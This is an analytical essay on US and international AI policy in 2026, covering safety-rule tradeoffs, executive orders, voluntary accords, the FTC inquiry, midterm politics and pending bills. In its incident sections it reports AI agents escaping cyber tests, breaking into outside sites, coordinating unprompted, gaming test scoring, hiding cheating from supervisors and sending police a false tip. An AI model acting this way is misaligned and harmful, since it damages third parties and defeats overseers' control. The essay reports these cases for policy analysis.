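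Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because a rule can reduce one danger by more than it increases another. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the United States has an 80% chance of building superintelligence first, and that whichever country builds it first has a 10% chance of losing control of it. A safety rule would reduce the American risk of losing control to 8%, but also reduce the country's chance of being first to 78%. Let *L* be the harm from a loss of control, and *D* the harm from a superintelligence that China builds first and keeps under its control.

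The rule reduces the expected harm from losing control by 0.78 × 0.02 × *L*, or 0.0156*L*. It increases the expected harm from losing the race by 0.02 × 0.9 × *D*, or 0.018*D*, because in the 2% of cases where it gives China the lead, China keeps control of its AI nine times out of ten. The rule is worth having if losing control is at least 1.2 times as bad as losing the race. The table gives this break-even ratio for a slower rule and for a rival that is twice as likely to lose control.

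| | Rival as careful as the US (10% risk) | Less careful rival (20% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule costs 2 points of the chance of winning | 1.2 times as bad | 1.2 times as bad |
| Rule costs 20 points | 15 times as bad | The rule is never worth having |

A safety rule that causes little delay is easily justified in either column. One that causes a long delay is justified only if losing control of AI would be far worse than losing the competition with China. That is easy to believe if loss of control means extinction, but much harder if it means a contained accident.

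The bottom right cell is the best case for the race view. If the likely winner in America's absence is careless, a rule that slows America a lot makes loss of control more likely, so even someone who feared only extinction should oppose it. This calculation assumes that the race ends when somebody wins. If the careless country builds its own system a year later, the danger arrives anyway, so finishing first helps only if the winner can use its lead to prevent that.

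Timing also gives the race view some support. A country with a year's lead can use some of that time for safety, but only once. It would do better to slow down when its systems are close to dangerous and researchers know what to test for than to use up the year on weaker systems. This is a serious argument against slowing development early. It depends on officials knowing when the dangerous point is near, which they can learn only through the kind of testing that Beall and Clark asked Congress to fund.

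Some rules would also help America in the race. Mahnken warned that America could lose by being careless as well as by being slow, since China could take what American companies had built. If spies can copy a finished model, China gains from American progress too. A legal duty to protect models from theft makes an American lead more likely to last and helps keep dangerous systems away from criminals. Such a rule raises the chance of winning in the arithmetic above, so it's worth having even if it does nothing about loss of control.

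Open release is harder to judge for people who put the race first. Beall told the committee that Chinese companies can download an American model's parameters and run them on chips they already own, which undermines the controls on chip exports. The Action Plan nevertheless encouraged American companies to release open models, so that developers around the world would build on American technology rather than China's.

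## January–October 2026: AI incidents and the government response

India hosted the fourth international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Like the Paris summit, it was mainly about investment and wider access to AI. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed its non-binding declaration. The United States also endorsed it this time, although Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told delegates that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

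In March, following Trump's December order against state AI laws, the White House published a legislative framework. It asked Congress to override state rules on AI development, protect children who use AI, and not create a new federal regulator. On severe risk, the White House mainly asked that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models. In early spring, official attention to AI risk in Washington was still limited to a little monitoring.

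### Claude Mythos Preview and the June order

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected customers because the model was so good at getting past computer security. On 16 April a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on AI, where many members openly worried about the announcement, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story reposted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the experts whether people might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

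Robert Atkinson, founder of ITIF, the think tank behind the "Luddite Award", told the members he didn't think AI would kill anyone in that way. But he said the government should seriously fund safety research, because people need to know much more about how the models work.

The members worried about different problems. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might stop American forces from killing because it judged the action immoral. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible guardrails. In Kingdon's terms, AI had become a problem for these members, but they did not agree on what the problem was, so no single proposal could have satisfied them all.

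Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he had postponed the signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier, a few hours before it was due to start. The order lets developers give the government early access to "covered frontier models", those whose cyber abilities pass a threshold. It forbids anyone to treat this as a licence or clearance requirement, and Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause that rules out new "mandatory governmental licensing". The order also directs agencies to protect federal computer systems against attacks that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

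Sixteen months earlier, Trump had revoked Biden's rule requiring developers to report their largest models and the results of their safety tests. His government was now asking companies to provide similar information voluntarily. The new threshold is based on what a model can do rather than its training compute, so someone has to test a model to find out whether it meets it. A company can decline to take part if it doesn't want to find out, or doesn't want officials to.

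In August the White House described its voluntary framework to a handful of technology companies but did not publish it (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for its release, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. Until the government publishes the framework, outsiders can't judge what officials test for or how they would respond to a bad result.

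### Amodei on why advocates had asked for so little

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the order was a step in the right direction but too small. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same month, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons why safety advocates, including Anthropic, had previously asked governments for so little. The first was that most policymakers judged AI by what it could do at the time, when it looked about as important as the latest consumer app. The second was that nobody knew what form the severe risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real danger. Advocates therefore asked for transparency laws, controls on chip exports and data on jobs. He wrote that these measures "are not enough" but had felt like all that was possible.

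The first reason is only partly convincing. California's legislature had passed SB 1047 in 2024, so some lawmakers were ready to do much more, and Anthropic itself had been lukewarm about the bill. The second reason is better, because it is a developer's version of the evidence dilemma and explains why a company that feared catastrophe could still oppose a badly designed rule meant to prevent it.

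Amodei thought Mythos had settled whether the risks were real. He now wanted governments to treat frontier models like aircraft. Developers would have to submit them to technical testing and audits, and governments could block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards. Trump's order had ruled out this kind of approval requirement a few days or weeks earlier.

The comparison with aircraft works well for some dangers. Testers can give a model software with known flaws and count how many it finds, so a standard for cyber ability seems feasible. But aviation inspectors also have decades of crash investigations to learn from, and nobody has a similar record for systems that evade their overseers. Amodei's own objection to the proposals of 2023 and 2024 still applied to loss of control in June 2026.

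### The agents that left their tests

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. An independent investigation published by METR on 26 August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, and that stealing the answers was secondary.

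On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests it had misconfigured. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that these tests went back to April. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked several sites, including a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In October Anthropic's models tried to get into sites at various levels of government, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

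None of these incidents was a catastrophe. They matter mostly because of who noticed what, and when. Hugging Face knew it had a problem before OpenAI knew it was the cause. Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, had a failure in April that the public did not hear about until the end of July. In the Medicare case, the victim was a foreign government that had no say in how an American company ran its tests. The Philadelphia tip, the smallest of these cases, shows that an agent can waste the time of people unconnected to a test without breaking into anything.

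Several of these failures occurred during the tests that governments had been asking for since 2023. Testers have to let a model try to attack computers to find out whether it can, and if the test environment is poorly contained, the test can cause the harm it is supposed to measure. A law that required more testing but set no standard for containment could therefore increase the number of escapes. Critics of regulation could fairly raise this point, but it is an objection to careless testing requirements, and companies would run such tests for their own purposes even if no law required them.

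### Bad containment or bad behaviour?

Some people think all of this happened because engineers told a system to practise breaking into computers and then failed to contain it. In September, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cyber tests that end in hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's test, and its reported failure to contain the damage after discovering it, "reckless". The phrase "rogue AI" is also convenient for a company with a badly run laboratory, because it shifts blame to the system. Timnit Gebru and her colleagues made a similar argument in 2023 about talk of digital minds.

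Poor containment explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face. It explains less well why about 700 of them took part while about 500 in the same test did not, though this comparison is weakened by the possibility that some of the 500 never saw the others' messages. It also explains less well why agents that were supposed to work alone pooled their findings without being asked. If containment were the whole explanation, escapes should also have become rarer after the companies tightened it in August. The Press Trust of India reported that another OpenAI agent got past its restrictions on 20 September, and Anthropic's October cases followed. But the companies were also looking much harder by then, so they were likely to find more cases.

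The answer matters a great deal in deciding whether to ban superintelligence, but much less in deciding whether to regulate testing. If better engineering can keep agents inside their tests, people have less reason to stop building them, whereas agents that coordinate unprompted may become harder to contain as they improve. An escape caused by negligence is at least as good a reason to regulate testing as one the agents planned. Governments regulate the containment of viruses and toxic chemicals, for example, even though neither can plan an escape.

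### Two months of statements, then an accord

Governments did little in public until September. The table lists the main responses by what each created.

| Response | What it created | Position by December |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter and Amodei's second essay | Statements, and a promise by two companies to admit outside evaluators | OpenAI had partly kept the promise |
| UK Joint Committee on Human Rights report | A recommendation | No law |
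| UN Security Council briefing | Statements | Nothing binding |
| US–China incident channel and dialogue | A forum without rules | A joint position on military AI; no major agreement |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments | Deadlines, the first on 31 December |
| FTC inquiry | A legal duty on two companies to hand over documents | Demands sent in October |
| Super Intelligence Force | A task force | Report due around 1 February 2027 |
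| Australian hearing | Evidence on the record | No duty from the hearing itself |

People inside the AI companies acted first. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. Employees of AI companies called for government intervention, some in a joint letter. On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company would support global standards even if they slowed the growth of AI's abilities.

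Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

Two months later, there was some visible progress on the first step but little on the second. In mid-November, Zvi mentioned in *AI #195*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that OpenAI had new "somewhat embedded evaluators". The same issue listed new flagship models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies can release models while keeping to a slower pace, but nobody had said what that pace should be, so nobody could tell whether they were keeping to it. The companies could hardly agree on a pace privately, because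 American antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to restrict output as a serious offence. A common pace therefore probably needs a government to set it or at least permit it.

Trump initially called the issue a "hoax" and wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senate Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day.

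Two weeks later Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They also said they would work to stop their systems from getting into other people's computers "in unintended ways" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). The accord improved on the White House commitments of 2023 by addressing what had actually gone wrong, but it had no more legal force than they did, and Trump described it as "morally binding".

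Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. By December it had only set deadlines. Officials met the signatories on 3 December and, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that each company would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. A company that signed in September could therefore take three months to hire an auditor and still meet the deadline. By 31 January 2027, each company would also have minimum standards for its internal controls and "aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

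In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points to a loophole in the audits by asking who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain business if the government required accreditation. The question is still a good one, because an accord that lets a company choose its auditor has the weakness that METR's Rif Saurous described to California senators.

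### The Super Intelligence Force and the FTC

Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump announced a task force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term, and he has no background in technology. The task force is called the Super Intelligence Force, but the name refers to AI in general. In late September Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). In federal documents after that date, the term may therefore mean any AI system, not only one far beyond human ability.

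The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Its most useful task may be to review how people report AI-related hacks and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. Clayton, who is now in charge of deciding how much safety the government should ask for, repeated the race argument. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", because a country that is behind has less power to deal with the dangers.

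Clayton may leave much of the work to the industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that he might let the leading companies set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. He knows the model from finance, where an industry body writes rules for American brokers and punishes members who break them. That body has power because federal law requires most brokers to join, and because the SEC supervises it and must approve its rules. A voluntary AI body would have neither compulsory membership nor a government supervisor, so a company that disliked a standard could leave.

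The Justice Department launched its own task force on 5 November to work with Clayton's. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's targets as foreign states, transnational criminals and people engaged in fraud. These are all cases of misuse, whereas the incidents that had caused the alarm involved no foreign state or criminal.

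The FTC inquiry put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic than any other federal step. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on 30 September that the agency had been investigating both companies since before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Two weeks later, the agency sent each company a compulsory demand for documents, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also wants senior executives to testify under oath.

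This partly supports Trump's claim that the government already has plenty of power over AI companies. The FTC can punish a company that misleads customers about safety or fails to take reasonable precautions, and it didn't need a new law to start asking questions. But its powers concern unfair and deceptive business practices. It can investigate a dangerous test afterward, but it has no authority to approve one beforehand. Criminal law fits even less well, because the main federal hacking statute punishes people who intend to break in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended its agents to attack Hugging Face.

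Ferguson also helps lead Clayton's force, whose first stated purpose is to keep America ahead. He can pursue both aims honestly, but he will have to choose between them if his investigators recommend an order that would slow a leading American developer.

### Abroad: the hotline, the Security Council and two parliaments

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a post for a security think tank, notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, and says in its title that the two capitals "need a habit of talking".

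The events of the summer show why a hotline would be useful. If the portal that OpenAI's agent entered had belonged to a Chinese ministry or power company, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers and would have had to decide within hours whether the American government was behind it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, made this point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to The Straits Times. But a call could help only if the Americans knew what had happened, and in July OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own agents. A hotline therefore depends on domestic reporting rules, which Washington still lacked. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, also asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who answers at each end.

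Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This widened a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that Bessent limited part of the new agreement to "major military actions", which leaves room for argument about smaller ones. Xi also called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to China's state news agency.

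The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found that the meeting produced no major breakthrough. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that Trump told the wider summit in Shenzhen that America opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. Americans could cite the autumn's talks as evidence either that China will never accept limits or that it might. Neither government has offered a limit that the other could check, so the question is roughly where it was in 2025, except that the two sides now have a place to discuss it.

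Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September and, the Associated Press reported, described AI as a possible risk to everyone. The briefing gave governments of countries that build no frontier models a rare chance to hear this warning directly from people who build them. The council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States can veto them, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen make it fairly clear that it would veto one on AI.

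In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called on 14 September for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The governing Labour Party had promised in its 2024 manifesto to set binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. A week before the committee reported, the government published an update on its AI work that listed no such bill, so Britain's testing body still depended on the companies' cooperation. Australia's hearing on AI responded more directly to a local injury, but politicians at a hearing can only ask questions, so a company with its laboratories in California will worry more about the FTC's demand.

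### Did the incidents act as focusing events?

The Hugging Face attack meets most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden, it revealed the possibility of worse harm, and it affected a definite community, the developers who use the site. It fits less well on timing, because people learned about it in stages, from the first disclosure on 16 July to METR's report six weeks later. Later incidents also made escapes look less rare, so by October each new case was more like another reading on an indicator.

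AFP reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief* (Khaleej Times, 2026) that existing worries about AI in Washington "gained force" from the run of incidents. That seems right for Congress, since Hawley's inquiry was directly about the Hugging Face attack and he sent OpenAI 16 questions about it. The effect on the White House is harder to show. Trump was still calling the danger a hoax two months after the attack, and he signed the accord only after the heads of the leading companies had publicly asked for a slower pace.

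The government response had other causes too. Mythos had alarmed members of the House in April, before anyone had disclosed a breach. The FTC had opened its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its role. According to LaCasse, sources told the news site Semafor that the Senate's most promising safety bill owed more to Coxon's resignation than to anything else. An election was also two months away, and voters were already angry about data centres. Still, Coxon's warning might have gone almost unnoticed in a year without escapes, so the incidents may have mattered mostly because they made people believe the insiders.

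The incidents led officials to devote far more time and staff to AI risk. But by early December, the incidents had not yet changed what the federal government required a developer to do before it trained, tested or released a model. In June the government had a voluntary scheme and explicitly refused to license models. In early December it had a second voluntary scheme, two temporary task forces and an investigation under existing law, and it still refused to license models.

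### Can the companies manage the risk alone?

Several companies acted to reduce the risk. OpenAI paused some training in August and again in September. Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns. These decisions cost money, and no law required them. The companies also disclosed much of what the public knows about the incidents.

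Every part of this depended on the companies' own judgement. OpenAI decided when to pause and when to resume, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. Outsiders had to rely largely on its word that the problem was under control. Customers and courts might have dealt with a single careless firm, but four leading developers disclosed breaches, including the one that has publicized its caution the most. OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying that every major laboratory has found the same problem. Whether or not that defence works in court, it is quite good evidence that the industry as a whole was not managing the risk.

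Escapes that a company regards as minor can also add up to a large risk. Suppose that 80 of the occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents each had an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of seriously harming outsiders. The chance of at least one such harm would be 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. If better containment reduced the chance each time to 0.1%, the total would fall to about 8%. Most of the benefit would go to people like the staff of Hugging Face, who have no way to pay for better containment or insist on it.

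Liability, which Ferguson proposes, is a serious option for harms like these. The earlier argument about private incentives concerned disasters that cost more than a company is worth, and none of the incidents of 2026 came close to that. OpenAI and Anthropic could have compensated every victim with a small fraction of their money. If courts made developers pay for harms of this size, developers would have nearly the right incentive to prevent them, without a licensing office or a new regulator.

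The summer's incidents did not prove the whole case for stricter rules, though advocates have sometimes written as if they did. The case for restricting development still depends on much larger harms, which no one has seen. But the companies' controls failed repeatedly in these incidents, when the stakes were small, and that is a reason to doubt they would work if the stakes were larger.

Victims also can't use liability law unless they know whom to sue. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, but OpenAI identified the link to its own test. A smaller organisation might never have noticed the intrusion, and a company less willing to disclose its role might never have told the victim. Even people who would otherwise leave the matter to the courts therefore have a reason to want one binding rule requiring companies to report escapes promptly to the government and the victims.

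## November–December 2026: The US midterm elections and the bills before Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They also gained six governorships, which gave them 30, their first majority of governors since 2011. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Any bill that the old one has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

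AI helped the Democrats, but it wasn't the main reason they won. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the economic issues behind Trump's victory in 2024 had hurt his party in 2026. Nazzaro and Frazin list the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy as voters' top concerns in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Even Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stricter AI rules, ranked AI fourth or fifth. Voters' answers to the pollsters are hard to reconcile with one investment analyst's comment to Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

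### What voters said about AI

NBC's exit-poll figure of 56% combines the 23% of voters who called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress with the 33% who called it a "major" factor. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the issue as data centres, while Crowell & Moring describe it as AI and data centres. On either wording, the answers mix local objections to data centres with fear of AI itself.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked more useful questions in September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents the results, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives more of the figures.

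| Question | Result | Worries that could explain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was it a factor in your vote? (NBC) | 56% crucial or major | Bills, jobs, land, loss of control |
| Would you oppose a new data centre in your community? (NBC) | 76% yes | Mostly local ones |
| Will AI harm society more than it helps? (NBC) | Two-thirds yes | Almost any |
| How fast is AI developing? (AP-NORC) | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" | Jobs, loss of control |
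| How important is it that government keeps AI under human control? (AP-NORC) | About 80% "extremely" or "very" | Loss of control |

Only the last question clearly concerns severe risk. About as many people wanted the government to protect workers. Only about half rated technological innovation as highly important, and slightly fewer rated competition with China that highly. That competition had been Washington's main reason for avoiding AI rules in 2025. Republicans cared more about it than Democrats did. About half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats.

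It is easy to support human control when the pollster mentions no downside. Wiblin cites stronger evidence, a finding that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if those rules slow development. People may still change their minds when they learn how long the delay is or what they would lose because of it.

Many people hold several of these worries at once. A Minnesota truck driver told the AP that his biggest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up *The Terminator*. Nobody could tell from his ballot which concern he wanted Congress to address.

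### Data centres on the ballot

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres. They chose the more restrictive side in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

Other published counts differ, partly because they cover different periods. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports a Ballotpedia tally for the whole year, in which 46 of 47 decided measures favoured more limits. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives a consultancy's count of 44 restrictive measures in November alone. Counts also depend on what qualifies as a measure. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes non-binding advisory questions as well as outright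 bans.

Most of the measures were milder than the headlines suggested. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counted only about six localities that had voted specifically to ban data centre construction. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Many others, especially in the Midwest, cap a centre's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or pause approvals for a limited period, such as 180 days.

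These measures concern electricity, water, noise and land. A 25-megawatt cap applies whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or storing photographs, and a developer can build in another state instead. If enough towns adopted caps, computing power might become scarcer and frontier AI might slow a little, but companies that already own large data centres would face less competition.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent lost jobs, energy prices and the corrupting influence of technology billionaires to voters. He didn't mention loss of control, although his group worries about superintelligence.

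Candidates drew on the same grievances. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost even though he had promised to stop issuing permits for data centres. Candidates mentioned extinction less often, although Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia complained after winning his race that technology tycoons were building bunkers while warning of it.

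The election therefore gives Congress a strong political reason to act on household electricity costs. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centres. The evidence for a political reason to regulate frontier models comes mostly from the AP-NORC poll, and the election results add only a little.

### What the campaign money bought

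Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the midterms. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter safeguards and has backing from Anthropic, another AI developer. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself.

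Estimates of the total vary. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that found $79 million spent across 68 seats in Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own figures, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Their combined total is higher than the tracker's, probably because it includes state races and other costs.

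The biggest contest was the June primary for a safe Democratic House seat in New York City, where Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of official filings gives a slightly lower total, $21.3 million, or 42% of the two networks' spending on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money may have helped replace one advocate of regulation with another.

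Bores's defeat also hurt Leading the Future. It mobilised safety advocates, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's allies then spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican, in the South Carolina Senate race. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

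Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom ten won. These win rates are almost no evidence of influence, because Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats, where its candidates would have won without help. Its spending did not always secure agreement either. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who came out for state AI regulation after he was elected governor of Florida. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who had already written California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who had already worked on Colorado's AI law.

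The industry needs fewer allies in Congress to block a bill than its opponents need to pass one. Forty-one senators can stop most bills, and Republicans will hold 44 seats.

### The main bills

The table gives the position in the first days of December.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced development, create a federal department, ban superintelligence | In committee in both houses since September |
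| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports; allow emergency orders against a model | Introduced in June; under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers to be able to shut systems down; let the homeland security secretary order it | Its sponsor plans to push it in the new Congress |
| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | Let victims of hacking by AI agents sue operators and developers | Proposed |
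| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Require prompt reports of incidents, including loss of control | An outline |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China | Candidate for the annual defence bill |

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar wrote the strictest of these bills. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, summarises the House version, which covers AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as the EU's. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release a new one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. After that, they would need the department's approval before each release. Anyone who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

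The pause has no fixed end date. A president who wanted development to resume would have good reason to staff the department quickly, but he would also choose who ran it. A ban on modifying existing systems would also seem to stop a company from retraining a model to fix a dangerous fault, unless the final text makes an exception.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Roll Call reports that it would also cover "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* notes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors. If that counts as deception, the ban might forbid models that already exist. Someone could support a ban on superintelligence and still want a narrower definition. Steinhauser praised the sponsors for taking the danger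 seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with support from both parties. The bill would mostly require monitoring, but it would also give the commerce secretary one strong power, to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". An administration that dislikes regulation could leave that power unused, but the reports and audits would still give officials more information than they have now.

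The bill's sponsors disagree about preemption. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Suppose a federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. Under Trahan's approach, it would override California's 15-day limit, but California could later adopt the 48-hour limit that Newsom's advisers recommended. If federal law overrode every state rule on the subject, the 72-hour limit would apply everywhere. Trahan's approach would let states respond when Congress is slow, but companies would still face the varied rules they complain about. Courts would also have to decide which of two laws is stricter when, for instance, one requires more audits and the other faster reports.

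Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, reportedly plans a tougher bill that would ban models that can do this until federal safeguards exist.

The shutdown bill is simpler, but it has the same limit as the kill switch Newsom wants, because a developer can stop an escape only after noticing it.

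### Nvidia and the chip bills

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China.

The affair alone is weak evidence about chip policy, because none of these reports established that it had led to any chips reaching China. Government licensing records that a Republican committee chair released on 19 November are more relevant. They show that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted shipments of the model concerned.

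Several chip bills existed before the scandal, which mainly brought them attention. Lawmakers are trying to attach parts of four of them to the annual defence bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions. The AI OVERWATCH Act would also stop Chinese developers from using the most advanced chips remotely, through data centres abroad. Such restrictions might give the United States a longer lead over China, but they would not require American companies to use that lead to work on safety.

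### Counting votes

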